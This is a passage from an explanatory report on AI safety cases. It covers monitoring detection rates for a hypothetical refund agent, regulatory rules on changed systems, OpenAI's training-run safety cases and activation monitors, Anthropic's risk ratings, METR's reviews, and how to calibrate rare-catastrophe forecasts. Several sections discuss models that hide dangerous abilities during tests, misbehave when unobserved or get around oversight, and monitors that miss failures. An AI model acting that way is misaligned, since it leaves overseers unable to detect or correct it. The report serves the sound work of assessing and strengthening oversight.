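Expiry dates help with changes that nobody logs, such as fraudsters discovering that the shop pays out easily. Srivastava's rules don't allow an authorisation to outlast the evidence it depends on. The suggested maximum is 90 days for the systems that most need monitoring and a year for those that need it least, though these are illustrations, not findings. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests that evidence about a stable classifier in an unchanging setting may last for years, while an agent in a shifting market may need recertification within weeks. (Anthropic's periodic risk reports also put reassessment on a schedule.)

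Checking time depends heavily on how often the test is repeated. The 3,000-task test takes 100 hours to check, so repeating it every 90 days would take about 400 hours a year. Repeating it every two weeks would take 2,600 hours a year, more than one person working full time could do.

Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the register improves decisions, that its only software implementation is a demonstration script, and that the burden of keeping such records at scale is unknown.

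### How quickly does monitoring notice a change?

Suppose the refund agent now handles 10,000 tasks a day. Staff review a random 200 of them at the end of each day and recognise 80 percent of the failures they see. If the failure rate jumps to 1 in 100, each reviewed task has a 0.8 percent chance of revealing a failure. The chance that staff find at least one on the first day is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)^200 ≈ 0.80.

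By then the agent has taken about 100 harmful actions. Smaller increases take longer to notice:

| New failure rate | Harmful actions per day | Chance of noticing on the first day | Average time to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 80% | just over a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 15% | about a week |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1.6% | about two months |

Finding a failure can take longer than the average suggests. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, staff have about a one in ten chance of finding nothing in the first two weeks, by which time the agent will have taken about 140 harmful actions. Staff review one task in 50 and catch four in five of the failures among them, so they catch about one harmful action in 63, whatever the failure rate is.

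But a single catch doesn't prove that anything has changed. An agent that has always failed once in 10,000 tasks will be caught about six times a year. If the manager reopens the safety case each time, her staff may start to treat the alarm as routine. She could wait for two catches within a fortnight, which would reduce false alarms to about one a year but double the average time to notice a rise in the failure rate to 1 in 1,000, to about 13 days.

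Under the single-catch rule, reviewing 1,000 tasks a day would cut that time to about two days, but would take 33 hours of checking each day. A filter that selected the most suspicious tasks could do better. If the 200 tasks it selected contained half of all failures, staff would catch 40 percent of harmful actions instead of 1.6 percent. But the filter may miss new kinds of failure, and the tasks it selects are not a fair sample for estimating the failure rate. Srivastava therefore reserves part of the monitoring budget for random audits.

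OpenAI uses a much faster system in its own research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

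At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the refund agent would take about four harmful actions with an hour's delay, instead of 100, if the monitor recognises the first failure. If neither the monitor nor the staff can recognise a doctored photograph, the delay is unlimited.

### What monitoring can replace

A month of reviews covers 6,000 real tasks from current customers. If staff find no failures, then even allowing for those they miss, the reviews rule out average failure rates above about 1 in 1,600 with 95 percent confidence, a tighter limit than the original test gave. Monitoring can therefore replace an ageing test as evidence about the agent's ordinary work. It can also show whether conditions such as the limit on fraud still hold.

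The shop's daily sample is much less effective as a safeguard for individual customers. Srivastava calculates the chance that a monitor prevents harm by multiplying the probabilities that it detects a failure, that somebody then acts in time, and that the action contains the harm. The sample detects only 1.6 percent of failures, so more than 98 percent of wrongful refunds would stand even if staff reversed every one they found. The benefit comes later, when the manager fixes the agent. An automatic check on every refund would contain about 65 percent of failures if it detected 80 percent of them and the other two stages each had a 90 percent chance of success.

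Monitoring can't replace tests done before release if the first failure would already be unacceptable. For example, staff can recover a refund but can't make a customer's leaked private details secret again. Monitoring also provides little evidence about conditions that haven't occurred, or about a model that misbehaves only when its inputs suggest nobody will notice. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) similarly calls monitoring AI agents during use a necessary layer of validation, but no substitute for the evidence gathered before and after it. According to the paper, most research on monitoring describes individual safeguards without connecting them to the system's requirements or to records an auditor could use.

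### Rules on changed systems

Regulators have to decide which changes to an approved product need a new assessment. In 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. In its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

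If a company retrains a program that reads medical scans, and the new version passes the tests in the plan, the company can release it without another application. It can't use the plan to give the program a new purpose.

The EU AI Act also treats planned changes more leniently. It requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

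The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for many systems and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A provider therefore needs to check which date now applies to its system.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, like the one inside the refund agent. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with them. Developers who sign its safety chapter write a report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable, and they must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think something has seriously undermined the explanation. This resembles a dynamic safety case, except that the developer judges when the explanation has failed.

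According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to reconsidering the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to the company's released models and, in some cases, to models that only its own staff use, to address the risk that a model could get around oversight.

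None of these rules would fully solve the refund shop's problem, even if they all applied to it. The manager could describe the store-credit tool and its tests in advance, as an FDA plan requires. But Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may change their models without notice, so she couldn't do the same for the next language model. The supplier might update its model report, but that report would be about the model, while the shop's claim is about an agent with particular tools, customers and limits.

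### Safety cases for training runs

A model changes even faster during training than after release. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

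Nobody can test the finished model before a training run begins, so a safety case for the run has to rely heavily on containment and on how staff will respond when something goes wrong. OpenAI recommends using versions of the model from the same training run to attack the sandboxes, the closed environments that hold the models. It also proposes live monitoring, a limit on how often models may recognise that they are being tested, and storage that prevents anyone from altering records of the models' actions.

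IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and that any of them could veto the training run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The automatic pause removes one of the weak points in the cyber case that Barrett and colleagues analysed, where safety depended on executives deciding to switch off a valuable system. The vetoes offer less protection than their number suggests, because the managers all work for the same company and face the same commercial pressure.

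OpenAI had introduced safety cases as part of its process by November 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. OpenAI also says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That is evidence that the company will sometimes delay a product for safety, though it doesn't show that a written safety case caused the delay.

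### Moving the threshold after the result

Suppose monitoring shows that the refund agent now fails once in 150 tasks, worse than the manager's claim of 1 in 200. She could fix the agent, or she could change the claim to "at most 1 in 100", find a reason why that is acceptable, and give the board a fully up-to-date safety case. Critics of constant revision worry about the second option. Under the traditional, rigid view of safety cases, such a rewrite at least looked like an admission of failure.

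Developers can set the thresholds in advance. Under Srivastava's rules, they set the highest tolerable failure rate before a test, and the claim counts as supported only if the test's upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than that limit. Otherwise the claim is unresolved. A manager who wants to go ahead anyway has to record her reason, who approved the exception and when it ends, and the claim remains unresolved. Under an FDA plan, the regulator also approves the tests before the manufacturer sees the results.

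Fixing the threshold isn't enough if the developer can still change what counts toward it. The manager could leave hers at 1 in 200 and decide that wrongful refunds under $20 are no longer harmful actions. She would also need to fix the definition of harm, how her staff choose tasks for review and the period over which they count failures, and keep all of this where she can't edit it unnoticed.

Some thresholds also need to change, as the one for Sizewell B's protection software did. The refund shop's threshold may become too lenient once banks settle refunds in seconds. A reasonable compromise would let the developer tighten a threshold at any time but require approval from someone with no stake in the product to loosen one. The looser threshold would apply only to results collected afterwards, and the original failure would stay on the record.

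Thresholds set in advance don't protect against a harm that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI had no threshold for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update, so what had already happened was bound to influence any limit it set afterwards.

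## How have AI developers stated their confidence, and what did reviewers find?

The refund shop's manager can state her confidence in numbers because she has 3,000 tasks to count. Developers of the most advanced models have no such count for catastrophes, and they have mostly stated their confidence in words. Anthropic's wording is the easiest to follow over time because the company has rated similar risks several times since 2025, and METR has reviewed several of those ratings.

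In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible". It was "reasonably confident" in this overall assessment and "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. A reader can't tell which phrase expresses more confidence. Anthropic gave no probability because it thought the routes to catastrophe were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on a precise figure.

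### Four ratings, then a higher one

In February 2026, Anthropic rated four risks from all its models together:

| Risk | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Sabotage by a model with access to important systems | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

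Only the last rating includes a separate statement about uncertainty. It is unclear whether Anthropic chose "low" over "very low" because it thought the danger was greater or because it knew less about it. The company prioritised kinds of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50 percent more likely, but it gave no figure for how likely such sabotage was.

Two months later, Anthropic assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk had risen but was still "very low", so the company had to add a comparison to report the change.

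In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company also rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than in earlier reports.

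### How the August argument works

The August report defines misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behaviour despite safeguards. It divides this risk into three parts. Known misalignment is bad behaviour that Anthropic already has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear in a wide range of situations, while unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each part, Anthropic multiplies together the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

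The factors have no numbers. Anthropic grades its main claims in words:

| Claim | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
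| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The list of ways things could go wrong | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low |

Four claims support Claim 3. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's alignment assessment each make unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and the details of how Anthropic trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Whether these four reasons together justify "very unlikely" depends on how far they share an assumption, for instance that a misaligned model would have shown signs of it by now.

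Assigning numbers to these phrases shows how imprecise they are. On the American intelligence agencies' scale, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent. Suppose the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 10 percent, and "somewhat likely" means a 60 percent chance that safeguards would prevent the harm. If a pervasively misaligned model would certainly cause a catastrophe unless safeguards stopped it, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 percent, which is too high to call very low. Anthropic must therefore mean something much smaller by one of its phrases, or think that such a model would rarely attempt anything catastrophic, but a reader can't tell which from the grades alone.

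### More risk or less confidence?

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes how Anthropic got from these claims to its final rating. Anthropic concludes that the risk they cover is "very low", but rates it "only low" out of caution because of increased uncertainty. It adds that its arguments probably still support the old rating. On this account, Anthropic's argument still produced the same risk estimate, but Anthropic trusted the argument less.

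For anyone deciding whether to accept the risk, lower confidence in the safety argument still means a higher risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 when the argument is sound and 1 in 100 when it isn't, a fall in confidence from 99 to 90 percent raises the overall chance from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 900.

The distinction matters more for deciding what to do next. More dangerous models would need stronger safeguards, while a better investigation might be enough to remove the doubt.

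The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic cited are evidence about how its models behave, but the company was also slow to notice the break-ins, which is a reason to trust its other reassurances less. Anthropic later found that one of the incidents dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February ratings. When the company called that model's sabotage risk very low, the record of the incident already existed, but nobody had found it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, which should restore some confidence.

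Part of the increase may also be real, since the August rating covers more capable models than the February one did. Anthropic distinguished the two causes in its own sentence, but the press mostly reported the change from "very low" to "low", and a one-word rating can't distinguish them.

thezvi makes a further objection. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so a total that includes this risk can't be lower than "low", however well the rest of the argument holds up. Anthropic uses Claim 8 to justify leaving engineered misalignment out of its main analysis, so there is no contradiction in calling the remainder very low. But if the headline rating is for all misalignment, it should have been at least "low" without any extra caution. thezvi leans towards "medium", and observes that nobody has strictly defined any of these grades.

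### What METR found

METR's review of the 2025 pilot report has the same ambiguity. In the executive summary, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is "low", but in the main assessment it agrees that the risk is "very low". If these terms were defined as separate levels on a scale, one of the two statements would be wrong.

In its review, METR graded the quality of the reasoning and the adequacy of the information for each major claim separately from whether it agreed with the claim. It agreed with the overall conclusion and with all nine judgments about particular routes to catastrophe, but only "mostly" with two of the three general claims that supported them. One of those two was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this did not rule out simple misaligned reasoning that the model never put into words, so some of Anthropic's conclusions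 about the model's behaviour and the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in the result.

Some of the evidence also had little to do with the claim it was meant to support. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, suggested a limit on the complexity of the plans it could carry out. METR replied that how easily a model is tricked is almost no evidence of whether it can do difficult work. It also wanted Anthropic to identify which evidence, if wrong, would change the conclusion.

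Anthropic revised the report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. A verdict of "agree" doesn't show this benefit of outside review. METR (2026) also wrote two versions of its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one for the published text and one for a revision it expected Anthropic to publish.

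METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the next review, was harsher. Anthropic had argued in February that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near able to automate AI research, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Because the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which the review examines in detail.

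The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance under 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1 in 1,000, so even a unanimous result could not have supported the term "very low".

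Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not question the other 11 in the same way, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer in conversation. Anthropic had also told employees in the survey that it was a main input for ruling the dangerous capability in or out, and had used a table heading to ask about abilities they didn't expect to see.

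In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question again. METR dropped the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

A trial METR ran in 2025 gave it reason to distrust such surveys. Experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, use neutral wording and either add an answer such as "under 1 percent" or let employees write any percentage.

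METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Its own tests had since found the model incapable of such research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's claim was probably true, but its published argument did not justify the confidence it expressed. METR's agreement alone is some evidence about Opus 4.6 but very little evidence about whether Anthropic's method will give the right answer for the next model, which won't have months of public use behind it.

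METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, and this soon became the main issue. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its pace, which is the company's threshold for an early warning. Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks at the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

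The reviewers of the August misalignment rating had much less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Reviewers who read only the developer's document can find a bad inference in it but are unlikely to find a false statement about what the company's systems are doing.

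Outsiders also have to consider the terms of each review. Anthropic could have vetoed the spring review of automated research and the October review, though it removed nothing from either. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence about the pace of its research, saying this evidence could help competitors. Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's public disagreements are some evidence of its independence, but readers still can't repeat its assessment.

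### The classifiers that were off

The clearest failure of a stated rating involved biological weapons, a part of the February report that METR did not review. Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of weapons "very low but not negligible". The first protection it listed for its more capable models was its classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block help with biological weapons.

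The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers weren't running on some platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The gap affected 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic did not know about it when it wrote the February report. In August, it changed the February rating from "very low" to "low".

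The February argument needed a side-claim that the classifiers ran wherever people used the models they were supposed to protect. Without it, evidence that the classifiers work well has no bearing on the unprotected conversations. Suppose a classifier misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and 2 percent of all dangerous requests arrive on platforms where it is off. The share that gets past it is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.03,

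three times the rate that tests of the classifier would suggest. A classifier ten times better would only bring this down to about 2 percent. Contractors whom a company has hired are presumably less likely than the general public to want a biological weapon, so the real effect was probably smaller than this example implies. The February rating was still too confident, because it relied on a protection that was partly missing.

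This rating was also one of those with no warning about uncertainty. Anthropic had warned of "substantial uncertainty" about new kinds of weapons, where it knew it understood the danger poorly, but gave no warning for a fact about its own software that somebody could have checked in an afternoon.

For its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its assessment was likely to depend on. A question about where each safeguard runs would belong on such a list, but asking it would not have been enough, because in February staff would probably have answered in good faith that the classifiers were on. Somebody had to send a test request through every platform and see whether it was blocked.

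### How other developers word it

OpenAI's safety framework sorts models by dangerous capability rather than by overall risk. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat the model as High as a precaution. Two months earlier, Anthropic had similarly turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, including the classifiers, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for weapons.

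This approach handles doubt about capabilities well, because a developer that isn't sure has to add safeguards and doesn't need to agree on a probability first. But it doesn't settle how confident anyone should be that the safeguards are sufficient. "Sufficiently minimize" is no more precise than "very low", and Anthropic's gap was in the safeguards.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so that it can examine a model more closely before the model becomes dangerous. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one kind of cyber risk but not the critical level. Readers can roughly judge from this how close the model is to the critical level, which they could not do from a rating of "low" alone.

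The company's researchers made a stronger statement in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025), which presents 5 tests of whether a model can get around oversight and 11 of how well it understands its own situation. The paper sketches a safety case for models that fail these tests, arguing that such a model is "almost certainly" incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. An external review of this case in 2026 included no assessment of confidence. Without one, a decision-maker can't tell whether the reviewers' criticisms should lower her confidence from 99 percent to 98 or to 60. METR's separate grades for reasoning and agreement are crude, but she can at least use them to judge whether a flaw threatens the conclusion.

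xAI's 2025 risk management framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the tests can check whether a model meets these limits, but the limits apply only to test scores. The framework gives no probability that a model which meets them will cause serious harm, though a reader could easily mistake the precise limits for an estimate of that risk.

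### What readers take the words to mean

Writers who agree on a phrase may still mean different probabilities by it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Anthropic's staff, who could settle on "very low" but not on a number, may also mean different probabilities by their phrase.

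Readers also misinterpret probability phrases, even when an official definition exists. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries understood sentences from climate reports. People typically took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the climate scientists intended, so they read "very unlikely" as more likely than it was meant to be. Adding the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

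A phrase such as "very low" needs its numerical range in the same sentence. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the American intelligence agencies' scale of probability phrases. Without a guide to the scale, 32 percent of interpretations matched it. When the text put the numbers in brackets after each phrase, 66 percent did. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, did not substantially improve the results. Few readers would benefit if Anthropic defined "very low" in an appendix.

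People also assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a more severe outcome, as Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found in *Communicating environmental risks*. A reader may therefore take "very unlikely" to mean a higher chance when it describes a catastrophe than when it describes a delayed train.

These experiments apply only indirectly to Anthropic's headline ratings, because "very unlikely" describes a probability, while "very low risk" combines a probability with an amount of harm. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a late delivery is a very low risk, but hardly anyone would describe a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction that way. Readers could therefore misunderstand the ratings in a second way, in addition to the one the experiments measured.

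### Words or numbers

The best argument for using words instead of numbers is that words don't imply knowledge that nobody has. If Anthropic had written "1 in 40,000" in 2025, readers might have assumed the figure had been calculated, when the company had only a collection of judgments about events that have never happened. Words also let a group publish a conclusion when its members can't agree on a figure.

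The same facts provide much of the case for numbers. A single number can mislead by hiding ignorance, and a phrase by hiding disagreement, but a range can express both. Ido Erev and Brent Cohen (1990) described a "preference paradox" in which most people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers. Words are more comfortable for the person who may turn out to be wrong. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer words, because it is hard to hold them to an estimate of "low".

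*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, found that nearly 900,000 numerical forecasts of world events became less accurate when rounded to the categories that verbal scales use. This is evidence that the precision in experts' numbers can carry useful information. However, the forecasts concerned questions such as elections and wars, whose probabilities are usually far from zero, so the study can't show that anyone can distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

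In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range around a figure lowered trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. A developer worried about losing the public's trust may therefore do better to write "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" than "low, but with substantial uncertainty".

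Anthropic could keep its verbal ratings and put a range of probabilities beside each one, as the experiments suggest. Ranges a factor of ten wide would show whether the move from "very low" to "low" was large or small. Its staff wouldn't need to reach a consensus, which they couldn't do in 2025. Each of them could write down a probability, as METR proposed for the survey, and the company could publish the spread. If half the answers were near 1 in 100,000 and the rest near 1 in 100, a regulator would learn more from that disagreement than from any single phrase that everyone would accept.

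## Can a claim about a rare catastrophe be calibrated?

Suppose half of Anthropic's staff put the chance of a catastrophe near 1 in 100,000 and the other half put it near 1 in 100. A regulator would want to know which half to believe. If the staff were weather forecasters, the regulator could compare their past forecasts with the weather. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, events she gives a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability she states. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) takes this definition from a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid.

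### Scoring a record of forecasts

Suppose the refund shop's manager made 200 small changes to her agent over several years. Before each one, she wrote down the chance that it would increase complaints:

| Stated chance | Predictions | Complaints increased | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Even a calibrated forecaster's results vary by chance. In 20 predictions at 60 percent, the number of increases would fall between 8 and 16 about 96 percent of the time, so a small departure from the expected 12 is weak evidence of poor calibration.

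A colleague who said "15 percent" before every change would also be calibrated, because complaints increased after 30 of the 200 changes. But his forecasts would not help anyone decide which changes to hold back.

A scoring rule such as the Brier score can distinguish the two forecasters. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 60 percent forecast scores 0.16 if complaints increase and 0.36 if they don't. The manager averages 0.1005 and her colleague 0.1275. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested language models with a prompt that describes two components of this score, calibration and resolution. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The manager and her colleague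 are equally well calibrated, so the manager's lower score comes entirely from better resolution.

The Brier score is also "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. If she believes the chance is *q* and says *p*, she expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. With a belief of 60 percent, she expects 0.24 if she says so and 0.33 if she exaggerates to 90 percent. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, she would do best by saying 100 percent.

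For rare events, the Brier score barely separates good forecasts from bad ones. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100,000. Her mistake makes her expected Brier score only 0.1 percent worse. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. The same mistake makes her expected logarithmic score about 46 percent worse, but almost all of that penalty comes from the one time in 1,000 when the event happens. Williams and colleagues used a version of the logarithmic score to judge their forecasts of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models.

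### Why catastrophe claims are hard to check

Suppose developers make 59 independent claims, each giving a catastrophe a 1 percent chance, and no catastrophe happens. If the true chance were 5 percent for each claim, the probability of seeing no catastrophes would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent, so this record rules out 5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. It can't rule out 2 percent, because there would then be a 30 percent chance of seeing no catastrophes.

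Distinguishing a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe from a 1 percent chance, with 95 percent confidence, takes 299 claims with no catastrophe. Even if 0.1 percent were exactly right, there would be about a one in four chance of a catastrophe among those 299 claims. Five developers who each made ten such claims a year would need six years to reach 299, and 60 years to make enough claims to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000.

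When a catastrophe is claimed to be rare, its occurrence is also much stronger evidence about the claim than its absence. Suppose a reviewer is 90 percent sure that a developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 is right, and thinks that otherwise the true chance is 1 in 100. If no catastrophe follows, her doubt falls from 10 to 9.9 percent. If one does, her doubt rises to 92 percent. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, makes the same point. If an event occurs that a system rated unlikely, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but the system probably isn't good. Even weather forecasters, who get new outcomes every day, see few rare ones. In the paper, a full year of data provided limited evidence about rain above 5 millimetres an hour and still less about heavier rain.

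Claims from the same developer are rarely independent. Suppose all 59 depend on the assumption that models don't hide dangerous abilities during tests, and that this assumption has a 5 percent chance of being false. If it is false, a catastrophe follows every claim. If it is true, no catastrophes occur. Each claim still has a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, but the chance of a clean record is now 95 percent instead of 4.8 percent. Fifty-nine clean outcomes would then provide no more evidence than one.

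Some outcomes may never become known. If a developer claims that a model has no hidden dangerous goals and nobody finds any, the claim is recorded as true. Suppose a developer makes 100 such claims with 99 percent confidence, ten are false, and people discover only one of the ten. The developer will appear perfectly calibrated. Anthropic's missing bioweapon classifiers went unnoticed for almost a year, and checking for them was much easier than checking a model's goals.

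Leaving out forecasts that are still open causes the opposite error. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, which gave less than a 10 percent chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 in the area where the Ridgecrest earthquakes struck in 2019, with magnitudes up to 7.1. Lehmann warns against counting this as a miss while leaving out the places where nothing has happened yet, since their forecasts run until 2038. The same bias appeared in a set of 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus, where including just 35 events with deadlines after the data were collected raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

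Lehmann proposes scoring only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, or asking for a separate probability for each year. A developer could use the second method by stating the chance of catastrophe for each year of a model's use instead of for its whole lifetime.

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose reviewers give each of 20 planned releases a 20 percent chance of a serious incident, the developer adds safeguards every time, and no incident follows. Calibrated forecasters would see no incidents only about 1 percent of the time, so the reviewers look alarmist even if every warning was right. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) describes an extreme version in which it snows exactly when the forecaster has put the chance of snow below 50 percent, so no forecaster can stay calibrated. The reviewers could make conditional forecasts instead, such as "20 percent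 if you release it as it is", but nobody can score those unless the developer ignores the warning. For less serious harms, the developer could run the version without the added safeguards in a closed test environment and count the failures.

Finally, a forecaster's record may concern the wrong kind of system. If she correctly judged 50 chatbots that could only write text, that is little evidence that she can judge an agent that can run a company's computers.

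### How well calibrated are technical experts?

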